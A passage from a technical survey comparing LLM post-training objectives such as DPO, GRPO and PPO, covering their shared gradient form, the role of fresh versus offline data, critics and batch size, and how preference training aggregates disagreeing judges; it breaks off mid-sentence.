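Several papers argue that DPO and GRPO are versions of one method, although DPO was designed to learn from preference pairs and GRPO was adapted from PPO. They base this on the gradient, which in both methods is a sum over responses of a weight times the gradient of the response's log-probability. The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and PPO also have this form.

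### One gradient with different weights

Shao and colleagues made this argument in the paper that introduced GRPO. They write the update of every method as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the source of the responses and $w_t$ is the weight, which they call the gradient coefficient. To get this form they assume one update per batch, so that every importance ratio is 1. They also average DPO's log-probabilities over tokens, which the standard DPO loss does not do. Setting length and the KL penalty aside, the methods compare as follows:

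| Method | Who writes the responses | Weight on a response | Scores new responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | People or another model | 1 | No |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model | 1 if correct, 0 if not | No |
| Online rejection sampling | The current policy | 1 if correct, 0 if not | Yes |
| DPO | Any model, in a fixed dataset | $\beta\sigma(-m)$ if chosen, $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ if rejected | No |
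| Online DPO | The current policy | Same as DPO | Yes |
| PPO | The current or a recent policy | Advantage of each token, from the critic | Yes |
| GRPO | The current or a recent policy | $(r_i - \bar r)/\sigma_r$ | Yes |

GRPO's KL penalty also fits this form. It adds $\beta(u - 1)$ to a token's weight, where $u$ is again the token's reference probability divided by its current one. With $\beta = 0.04$, if a token is now half as likely as under the reference model, the penalty adds 0.04 to its weight.

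The shared form is weaker evidence that DPO and GRPO are the same method than it seems. By the chain rule, any loss that depends on the policy only through the log-probabilities of some responses has a gradient of this form. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) point this out in *GVPO++* and identify a narrower property: in DPO and GRPO, but not in supervised fine-tuning, the weights for each prompt sum to zero. DPO's derivation subtracts one response's reward from the other's, which cancels the incomputable term $\beta \log Z(x)$. The same term cancels for a group of any size if the weights sum to zero.

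Their method, GVPO, uses this to combine the two. Up to a constant, its weight is

$$w_i = (r_i - \bar r) - (\hat r_i - \bar{\hat r})$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the implicit reward from DPO and the bars are group averages. The weights vanish when the implicit rewards differ from one another by as much as the actual rewards do, which is the condition for the KL-regularised optimum. For two responses, $w_1$ is half of $(r_1 - r_2) - m$. That is the gradient of IPO's squared loss, with the actual difference in reward as the target margin. GVPO has the same optimum whoever wrote the responses, provided that the source could have produced any response the reference model could.

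*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) connects the two families differently. It treats preference losses as estimates of the divergence between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, then extends the idea to numerical rewards by separating above-average responses from below-average ones. This produces a new family of losses, f-GRPO, rather than a redescription of GRPO. The analogy is also limited, because the same response can be chosen in one comparison and rejected in another, but with a fixed reward it can't be both above and below the average. For common choices of divergence, the optimum of f-GRPO therefore gives all its probability to above-average responses, much as DPO's optimum does when preferences are unanimous.

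### Two responses, one right and one wrong

The methods come closest when GRPO samples only two responses. Suppose $y_+$ is correct and $y_-$ is not. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, which makes the advantages +1 and −1. Without the length division and the KL penalty, GRPO's update is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)\big)$$

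A DPO step on the same pair has $\beta\sigma(-m)$ in place of $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The margin $m$ is zero at the start of training, so $\sigma(-m)$ is also $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the two updates are identical if $\beta = 1$ and differ only in size for other values of $\beta$. If both responses are right or both are wrong, GRPO's update is zero and DPO has no pair to train on.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) extends the comparison to groups of any size with right-or-wrong rewards. The contrast between correct and incorrect responses in GRPO's update, $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$, equals the average difference over all pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. A group of eight with two correct responses contains 12 such pairs, all weighted equally. When a reward model scores a group of two responses, their advantages are still +1 and −1, so only which one scores higher matters, as in a preference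 pair.

But two-response GRPO is just as close to the plain policy gradient. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, a correct response is paired with an incorrect one with probability $1-p$, so its average advantage is $1-p$. An incorrect response's average advantage is $-p$. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves that these averages equal the reward minus the true expected reward. Every mixed pair has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it cannot favour hard prompts, and the expected update is exactly $\nabla_\theta\, p$. The version of GRPO most like DPO therefore maximises ordinary accuracy, whereas large groups would maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

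### How well two responses work

In a paper whose full title includes "Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO", Wu and colleagues argue that GRPO works because it contrasts good responses with bad ones, and reject the usual view that it needs large groups to estimate its baseline accurately. Two responses to one prompt from the same model tend to have correlated gradients, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels some of the noise. If the correlation is $\rho$, an optimally scaled subtraction multiplies the variance by $1 - \rho^2$, which is 0.36 for a correlation of 0.8.

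They tested this by training three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using either pairs of responses or groups of 16. Training with pairs used 12.5% of the responses and 21% of the training time that groups of 16 required, and kept 98.1% of the performance. The 98.1% slightly overstates the result because it includes accuracy the models had before training. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models trained with pairs scored about 1 point lower and kept about 94% of the improvement. The two 1.5-billion-parameter models did slightly worse with pairs in all 15 comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model did better with pairs in 6 of 10, although in one run it scored almost 5 points lower on a benchmark of competition problems.

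These results are good evidence that groups of 16 are often wasteful, but weaker evidence that GRPO is DPO. The experiment only compares GRPO at two group sizes, and the standard theory of baselines can also explain the results. In GRPO, the contrast comes from subtracting the group mean, so "contrast" and "baseline" describe the same operation.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends pairs for prompts with success rates of 30% to 70% and warns that on harder prompts, with rates below 10%, both responses often fail. At a success rate of 5%, only 9.5% of pairs are mixed, meaning they contain both a success and a failure, compared with 56% of groups of 16. But 16 responses make eight pairs, and there is a 55% chance that at least one of them is mixed. Small groups therefore lose little on hard prompts if developers use the compute they save to sample more pairs. The main experiment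 did not sample more pairs, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

### What the shared form leaves out

The most important term in the formula is the easily overlooked subscript $(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}$, which specifies the distribution that prompts and responses are drawn from. The same weights can push a policy in opposite directions depending on where the responses came from.

In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, DPO on the pair "No" over "Never" moved the hidden vector by −1, towards "Yes". Suppose that the three words start equally likely and that only "No" is correct. Two-response GRPO weights the responses in a pair as DPO does, but it samples its pairs from the policy, so "No" is paired with "Yes" as often as with "Never". With the same word vectors, the contrast is 2 − (−2) = 4 against "Yes" and −1 against "Never", which average 1.5. The hidden vector therefore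 moves away from "Yes", and "No" becomes more likely.

A dataset with both comparisons would also have moved the policy in the right direction. But when the policy trains on its own responses, the average update is the gradient of the success rate, so a small enough step raises the success rate, which training on a fixed set of pairs does not guarantee.

The source of the compared responses also affects the policy DPO converges to. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) defines DPO's optimum relative to the distribution that produced those responses, and notes that this optimum generally has no closed form. How often each pair is compared affects the optimum unless judges' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the data cover every response. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, comparing each pair equally often left the policy at the reference model. If most of the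 comparisons were between A and B, the optimum would favour A over B.

DPO also gives a pair less weight as its margin grows. GRPO gives the correct response in a mixed pair (one correct, one incorrect) an advantage of +1, however much more likely that response has already become. Its updates shrink only because mixed pairs become rarer.

DPO's weight depends on the reference model through the margin, whereas GRPO without a KL penalty has no such dependence. This difference does not hold for every method in the two families, because SimPO drops the reference model and GVPO is a group method that uses it.

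### Experiments that separate data from weights

Shao and colleagues compared two forms of rejection sampling on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Both gave correct responses a weight of 1, but the offline version used responses from the starting model and the online version used responses from the current policy. They performed about equally early in training, when the two sources were nearly the same, but the online version did much better later. GRPO did better still. It also makes below-average responses less likely, but the weights were not the only change, because its rewards came from a reward model instead of a direct check.

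*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) separately studied the effects of training on fresh responses from the policy and of using a "negative gradient" that lowers the probability of bad ones. In one synthetic task, the reward favoured the shortest possible responses, which the reference model rarely wrote, and both fresher responses and the negative gradient helped. When the reward instead favoured responses of typical length, neither made much difference. On the tasks with unusual targets, DPO on fresh responses beat both offline DPO and PPO, so the two benefits add up. The source of the responses therefore matters most when good responses are unlikely under the starting model.

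A cleaner test keeps the loss the same and changes only the pairs. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, using the same settings offline and online. The offline runs used human preference pairs. For the online runs, they trained a reward model on those same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and paired the highest-scoring summary with the lowest-scoring one. They generated this new data once rather than at every training step. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO's across a range of dataset sizes.

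### Generating and verifying

This gap is puzzling because the reward model was trained only on the offline pairs, so scoring new summaries with it adds no information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove a version of the shared-optimum result for DPO and RLHF, which applies when the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions.

They tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Both used the same regularisation, and online training took no more gradient steps, so neither factor could explain the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples make optimisation easier. When the offline pairs came from the starting model itself, with GPT-4o choosing the winners, one round of online training from the starting model only matched offline DPO.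 But a round of online training from the DPO-trained model still improved it.

The favoured explanation is that recognising a good summary is easier than writing one. A separate reward model has to learn only the easier task, and reinforcement learning then searches among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO's implicit reward is a sum of the policy's own token log-probabilities, so learning it means learning to generate. Consistent with this, separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit rewards did, even with the same starting model and data. Reward models much smaller than the policy also picked the best of several summaries about as well as reward models of the policy's size.

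If the hypothesis is right, the gap should close when generating is no harder than verifying. Swamy and colleagues tested two such tasks. With two-word summaries, online training gained only about 1 point. It gained nothing on the other task, where the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. A verifier would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it.

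Both predictions held, but other explanations fit them too. A fixed dataset covers two-word summaries better than full-length ones because there are far fewer possible two-word summaries. A reward model that never sees the human-written summary may also predict ROUGE-L too poorly to improve the policy. The safer conclusion is that fresh responses help when something can score them more accurately than the policy's implicit reward does. A verifiable reward easily meets that condition. It also avoids the puzzle about information, because checking each new response adds information that was not in the original data.

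### Changing the objective on fresh data

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared DPO with GRPO while varying how often DPO received new responses. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems scored by an answer checker and, separately, on chat prompts scored by a reward model. Their version of GRPO omits the length division. It also makes only one update per batch, so it needs no importance ratio.

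| Training | New responses | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

Moving DPO from offline to online raised the mathematics score by 5 points and the AlpacaEval score by 30. Switching from online DPO to GRPO changed the mathematics score by 0.6 points, which is within the standard error. The chat results slightly favour online DPO, but they depend on which model is the judge. GRPO led on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4 when GPT-4o replaced the older GPT-4 judge used for the table.

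DPO and GRPO reached nearly the same final accuracy in mathematics even though they weighted prompts differently, so the weighting hardly affected the result. For DPO, Lanchantin and colleagues picked one correct and one incorrect response at random from each mixed group, so every such prompt began with equal weight. With large groups, the first DPO update increases $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which favours hard and easy prompts far more strongly than GRPO does.

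Somewhat outdated data also worked well. In mathematics, DPO with new responses only every 100 updates scored 58.9%, as high as any other method. Refreshing the data less often lets developers generate responses in large parallel batches. The result also suggests that the important distinction is whether the responses are ever regenerated as the policy changes.

The shared formula therefore removes some apparent differences between DPO and GRPO. Pairs and groups both contrast better responses with worse ones, and doing so requires neither a critic nor an explicit preference model. The evidence so far, mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, suggests that DPO and GRPO are close substitutes when the scorer is reliable and responses are regularly refreshed. Offline DPO remains a different method. Unlike GRPO, it can learn from human comparisons without a scorer, but it gets no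 correction when the policy moves towards responses that nobody compared.

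## Does the choice of objective change how well models perform?

In 2024, Xu and colleagues and Ivison and colleagues each compared DPO with PPO under controlled conditions and found that PPO performed better. Ivison and colleagues also found that the quality of the preference data mattered more than the choice between the two methods. Neither study covered more than three algorithms. In 2025, Spangher and colleagues compared 17 in about 3,500 runs, but Li points out that they used a single model size, so their ranking may not hold for larger or smaller models.

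Later studies disagree about which objective is best but agree more on how much the choice matters. An unstable or badly configured objective can ruin a training run, while stable, well-tuned ones tend to produce models that perform similarly.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li trained models with DPO and 19 variants, using the same code, data and optimiser for each. Every run started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct. The training and test problems came from GSM8K, and Li ran each loss five times with different random seeds. These 100 runs were part of a larger set of about 240.

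DPO averaged 49.8% on the test problems. Eleven variants scored higher and eight lower. In 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so Li used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.26%. No variant beat DPO by that standard. ORPO came closest, with a lead of 4.1 points and a p-value of 1.3%. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower.

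These results rule out very large gains, but not smaller gains that would still be useful. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so a variant with similar noise needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. Li's estimate that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference is much too optimistic.

There is also some doubt about the seeds, because a bug kept them from changing the order of the training data. In addition, 12 of the 20 losses ended with exactly the same value in all five runs, which is hard to reconcile with the runs' differences in accuracy. When Li fixed the bug and repeated five of the main methods at this size, their ranking did not change.

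SimPO's low score probably comes from its settings. Li used $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which is at most a twentieth of the $\beta$ that Meng and colleagues recommend. With Li's values, the gradient's weight falls to one half only when the chosen response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected one's by 5, which makes its typical token about 150 times as probable. In the earlier example, the ratio was only 1.65. Li's version of SimPO therefore kept pushing responses apart at almost full strength throughout training. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned $\beta$ separately for each loss and found that SimPO performed similarly to DPO.

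### Model size and answer format

The rest of Li's study compared fewer methods at more sizes. SimPO went from last place at 1.5 billion parameters to first place at 7 billion:

| Method | 1.5B, strict format | 7B, strict format | 7B, any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2% | 75.8% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
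| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | – | – |

The strict rule accepts an answer only if it is in the expected format. The looser rule takes the last number in the response, so it credits badly formatted answers but sometimes takes the wrong number. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of objective. Before any training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under the looser one.

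At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first under the stricter rule but fourth under the looser one, where DPO leads. Most of SimPO's rise therefore came from better formatting, which Li also identifies as the main cause. Under both rules, supervised fine-tuning falls from the best offline method at 1.5 billion parameters to the worst at 7 billion.

Li attributes these reversals to model size, but the runs differed in other ways too. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. LoRA is probably not the cause, because it gave much the same results as full training at 3 billion parameters. A bigger concern is that the larger model may also have had more training. A run took about 330 minutes at 7 billion parameters and 12 minutes at 3 billion, a far larger gap than the difference in size would explain.

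Scores for five of the methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, but the same trained models scored within 0.54 points of one another on MATH. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. The experiment can't show that this holds for harder problems in general, because every model trained only on GSM8K, for about 150 updates of eight prompts each. MATH therefore tested how well brief training on easy problems carried over to hard ones, and if little carried over, the scores would be close under any objective. The 0.54-point spread on MATH is also smaller than the sampling error of a single score on its 5,000 problems, about 0.6 points, so the change in ranking between the two tests isn't evidence of a real difference between the methods.

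The runs with other GRPO variants are even harder to interpret. CISPO scored 5.2% at 1.5 billion parameters, far below the untrained model. Between 73% and 85% of its tokens fell outside the clipping range, and its measured KL divergence was not a valid number, which suggests a fault in the implementation or its settings. GSPO scored 39.6%, about 18 points behind GRPO, but its checkpoint was taken after the first of three passes over the data.

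### When a critic pays for itself

According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1 succeeded with GRPO, partly because critics are unreliable. This is a particular problem in long responses. With PPO's $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, a reward at the end of a 1,000-token response has a weight of less than $10^{-22}$ in the estimate for the first token, so that estimate depends almost entirely on the critic.

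VAPO, a version of PPO from 2025, addresses this by adjusting $\lambda$ to the response's length $H$:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H}$$

The weight of the final reward at the first token is then about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, regardless of response length. VAPO also trains the critic before policy training begins and adopts DAPO's changes to the loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that VAPO outperformed GRPO and DAPO. This was an early sign that a well-trained critic could still compete, but VAPO changed several things at once and, as Wei and colleagues note, used a single batch size.

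Wei and colleagues varied the batch size (the number of responses per update) in more than 1,200 training runs. They trained language models in 96 of these runs, and in the others they trained small networks to balance a pendulum or make a simulated animal run. GRPO and PPO used the same policy loss, so they differed mainly in how they estimated advantages.

The explanation they propose is that a critic makes the gradient less noisy but also biases it. They describe each estimator by two numbers. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the gradient from one response, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

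$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise, but no batch size can raise the cosine above $c$. Suppose GRPO has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, while PPO has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$. With 100 responses per update, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.30 for GRPO. The two are equal at 1,500 responses, and at 10,000 the expected cosine is 0.80 for PPO and 0.95 for GRPO.

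In the control tasks, where the true gradient takes little compute to estimate, the formula predicted the measured cosine with a median error of 0.003 in one task and 0.015 in the other. GRPO's noise scale rose steeply with the number of actions per episode, from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200 in the running task. Longer tasks therefore need larger batches before GRPO can catch up. PPO's critic didn't always reduce noise, as PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons on the running task.

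The same pattern appeared in two experiments with language models. One trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, and the other trained Qwen3.5-4B to complete tasks by running commands in a terminal. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much PPO relies on the critic. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the final reward has almost no direct weight at the start of a response, and at $\alpha = 0.5$, its weight there is 0.14.

| Task | Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
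|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | – | 33.8% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | – | 37.5% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | – | 39.1% |

PPO outperformed GRPO at small batch sizes. At large batch sizes, GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied lightly on its critic and outperformed the version that relied on it heavily. The terminal results come from one training run per setting, so they are less certain than the mathematics results, which average three runs.

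A critic also takes computing time. On the terminal tasks, however, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the GPU-hours (an estimated 91 against 342). The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for training the critic in advance, which Wei and colleagues did once and shared between runs. Even if all of those hours were counted against a single run, PPO would use less than half of GRPO's total. At 2,048 responses per update, where scores were equal, GRPO needed 18% to 29% less computation than PPO.

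### What a larger batch does

Scores rise down each column of the table partly because runs with larger batches used more responses in total. Every run on a task had the same number of updates, so a mathematics run with 4,096 responses per update used about a thousand times as many responses as a run with 4. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* that comparisons at equal numbers of updates are misleading for this reason.

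In one experiment, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO, and the learning rate was increased in proportion to the square root of the batch size. For batches of 512 to 8,192 responses per update, accuracy plotted against the total number of responses followed nearly the same curve. Beyond that range, the curves separated. When the batch size was doubled without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses than with the original batch size to reach the same accuracy.

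Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO at the same batch size, which is fair in the amount of data used. But they kept the learning rate fixed, and a noisier gradient usually calls for smaller steps. A lower learning rate might therefore have narrowed the gap between GRPO and PPO at small batch sizes.

### A run's ceiling and its speed

Comparing objectives at one point in training can favour one that learns quickly but stops improving early. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each run:

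$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^b}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the accuracy on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours, and $R_0$ is the starting accuracy. The ceiling $A$ is the accuracy the run would eventually approach. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours needed for half of the total gain, and $b$ sets how steeply accuracy rises.

Suppose two runs start at 30% with $b = 1.5$. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but takes 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain. After 2,000 GPU-hours the first run leads by 45% to 41%, but after 16,000 the second leads by 58% to 50%. Someone who compared them only at 2,000 GPU-hours would pick the wrong method for a long run.

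Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on such comparisons, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. They started from GRPO with DAPO's clipping and no KL penalty, then changed one component at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Replacing the DAPO loss with CISPO or GSPO raised the performance ceiling by a large margin. Computing the output layer in 32-bit precision, MiniMax's remedy for the training–inference mismatch, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice among GRPO's, REINFORCE++'s and Dr. GRPO's ways of scaling advantages made almost no difference.

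These ceilings are extrapolated from short runs because the starting version became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Extrapolation worked well for stable runs. In the longest one, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and accuracy followed the curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best options into a recipe called ScaleRL, which uses CISPO, and replaced one component at a time with the original option in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings were all about the same, within the 0.02 margin they estimated from three runs of the unchanged recipe. Going back to the DAPO loss mainly slowed learning, lowering the fitted exponent from 2.01 to 1.77. Even going back to lower precision made little difference to this model, though it hurt a larger mixture-of-experts model.

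A likely reason for the discrepancy is that several of the changes solve the same problem. The first comparison of losses used ordinary precision, so numerical errors distorted the importance ratios, and CISPO and GSPO may tolerate those errors better than the DAPO loss does. Once the rest of the recipe keeps training stable, a better loss makes less difference. Khatri and colleagues still prefer CISPO, partly because its results depend less on the exact value of its cap.

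### Why a loss can win one comparison and lose another

Some conflicting results come from the choice of starting model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested popular changes to GRPO on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each size they trained a base model, which had only been pretrained, and an aligned model, which had also had extensive post-training.

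Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 helped the aligned models but had little effect on the base models or made them worse. Only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models reached the limit, so moving it could not change much. Averaging the loss equally over all tokens, as DAPO does, worked better for the 8-billion-parameter base model, while averaging within each response first, as GRPO does, worked better for the aligned one.

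The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. On easy problems, the model soon got nearly everything right, so the standard deviation of the rewards became very small and dividing by it made training unstable. On hard problems, the division made little difference. This may be why Khatri and colleagues found the choice of scaling unimportant, since their 8-billion-parameter models levelled off at around 60% and so kept producing a mixture of right and wrong answers.

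Liu and colleagues then combined two changes: they normalised rewards using the group mean and the batch's standard deviation, and they weighted every token equally. They call this combination Lite PPO, although it has no critic. On base models, it beat both GRPO and the full version of DAPO. This ranking is less certain than the general finding that the best choice depends on the starting model, because the published settings list one random seed and all the models come from one family.

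The differences between losses were much larger in tasks with many steps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as an agent for household tasks described in text, online shopping, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and mathematics with a code tool. They searched for good settings for each method separately. On the household tasks, known as ALFWorld, the success rates were:

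| Loss | Success rate | After excluding harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4% | – |
| GSPO | 78.6% | – |
| CISPO | 54.4% | 78.9% |
| SAPO | 25.2% | 76.9% |

CISPO and SAPO learned faster than the other methods at first, then collapsed after about 130 steps. Wang and colleagues traced the collapse to bad responses that the policy had already made much less likely. Once a token in such a response has become much less likely, GRPO's clipping stops training from lowering its probability further, but CISPO and SAPO keep lowering it. Excluding these whole responses fixed the problem in both methods.

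GSPO did slightly worse than GRPO on Sokoban, but its average score across all four tasks was 13.3% higher in relative terms. That average mixes success rates with game scores on different scales, so the results for single tasks are more informative.

CISPO therefore did best in one careful study and collapsed in another. The most plausible explanation is that the tasks differed, though neither paper tests this directly. An agent's episode consists of many turns, and Wang and colleagues train on each turn as a separate example, so more of the data is out of date by the time the policy trains on it. In their experiments with GRPO, more outdated data lowered the success rate on household tasks from 60.8% to 52.7%. Khatri and colleagues trained on single answers and also filtered out problems that the model had mastered.

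### The loss compared with other choices

Most of these studies also changed something other than the loss, which gives a rough sense of how large the effect of the loss is by comparison. Effect sizes are comparable only within a study, because the tasks and the room for improvement differ between studies.

| Study | Change | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Li, GSM8K | Best variant instead of DPO, 1.5B | +4, not significant |
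| | GRPO instead of DPO, 1.5B | +9 |
| | 7B model instead of 1.5B, before training | +45 |
| Wei and colleagues, terminal tasks | Best PPO instead of GRPO, 512 responses per update | +6 |
| | Best PPO instead of GRPO, 2,048 responses per update | Less than 1 |
| | Four times the batch and data for GRPO, from 512 | +6 |
| Khatri and colleagues, mathematics | 32-bit output layer in the GRPO-like starting version | +9 in the ceiling |
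| | CISPO instead of the DAPO loss in the full recipe | Within 2 in the ceiling |
| Wang and colleagues, household tasks | GSPO instead of GRPO | +16 |
| | Imitating successful episodes before GRPO | +21 |
| | Narrower clipping range for GSPO | −10 |

Li ranks model size first, at about 50 points, and the loss function last, at about 1. The ranking is reasonable, but the first figure mostly measures pretraining, because the larger model was already 45 points ahead before training with any of the objectives. Khatri and colleagues offer a better measure of the effect of size during reinforcement learning. Their larger model, a mixture of 16 experts from Meta's Llama 4 family, passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training (2024)*, a survey, names model size as the most influential factor that Khatri and colleagues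 scaled.

They also found that larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but raised the level at which performance plateaued. The batch-size result may be partly due to the learning rate, since their setup lists a single constant rate, and Li and colleagues saw the same slow start when they enlarged the batch without adjusting the rate. With the total number of responses fixed, groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 gave almost identical curves.

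Data can matter as much as any of these. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, giving DPO fresh responses made far more difference than replacing online DPO with GRPO. On the household tasks, the largest gain in the table came from imitating successful episodes before reinforcement learning began. Comparisons of losses also depend heavily on tuning. On the same tasks, one poor choice of clipping range would have cut GSPO's lead over GRPO by more than half.

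## What else does the choice of objective change in a model's behaviour?

Two models with the same benchmark score can differ in whose opinions they express, how varied their responses are and which earlier abilities they have lost. Longer training can also improve one model and worsen the other. The objective, the reward and the data all influence these outcomes, so a difference between two models does not by itself show that the objective caused it.

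### When people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single score, but most preference datasets combine the judgements of people who want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. If most users come from high-income families, most will prefer answers that don't mention grants for low-income students. Training on these preferences teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, which helps the majority slightly and harms the students who need them.

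They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one. To see why, write $u(a)$ for the fitted score of response $a$ and $p(a,b)$ for the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$. If the data compare every pair equally often, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(u(a) - u(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b)$$

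The right-hand side is proportional to the Borda count, and the left-hand side is larger for responses with higher scores, so scores and Borda counts rank responses in the same order. The result assumes unlimited data and a network that can fit any scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends it to DPO, whose implicit rewards also give this ranking.

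A Borda count measures how often a response wins, which can differ from how much people value it. Shirali and colleagues imagine three groups of equal size rating short, medium and long summaries. The first group's ratings are 0, 1 and 4, the second's are 4, 1 and 0, and the third's are 0, 1 and 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average rating, 1.00 against 1.33 for the others, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the others. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes each length equally often, the optimal DPO policy writes medium summaries 36% of the time. A policy optimised for the average rating would write them less than 2% of the time.

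DPO's ranking also depends on which responses the dataset contains. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of two others. They note that no method can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, so the limitation comes from the data as well as from DPO, and RLHF shares it.

### A 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, 40% prefer answer B, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. For DPO and RLHF, the optimal odds of A are $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the 60/40 split, but at 0.1, a typical value for DPO, it gives A 98% of the time.

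GRPO combines preferences differently. Vojnovic and Yun derived the policy at which its training would settle, leaving clipping aside. For groups of two responses and a question with two possible answers, the probability of the more popular answer is

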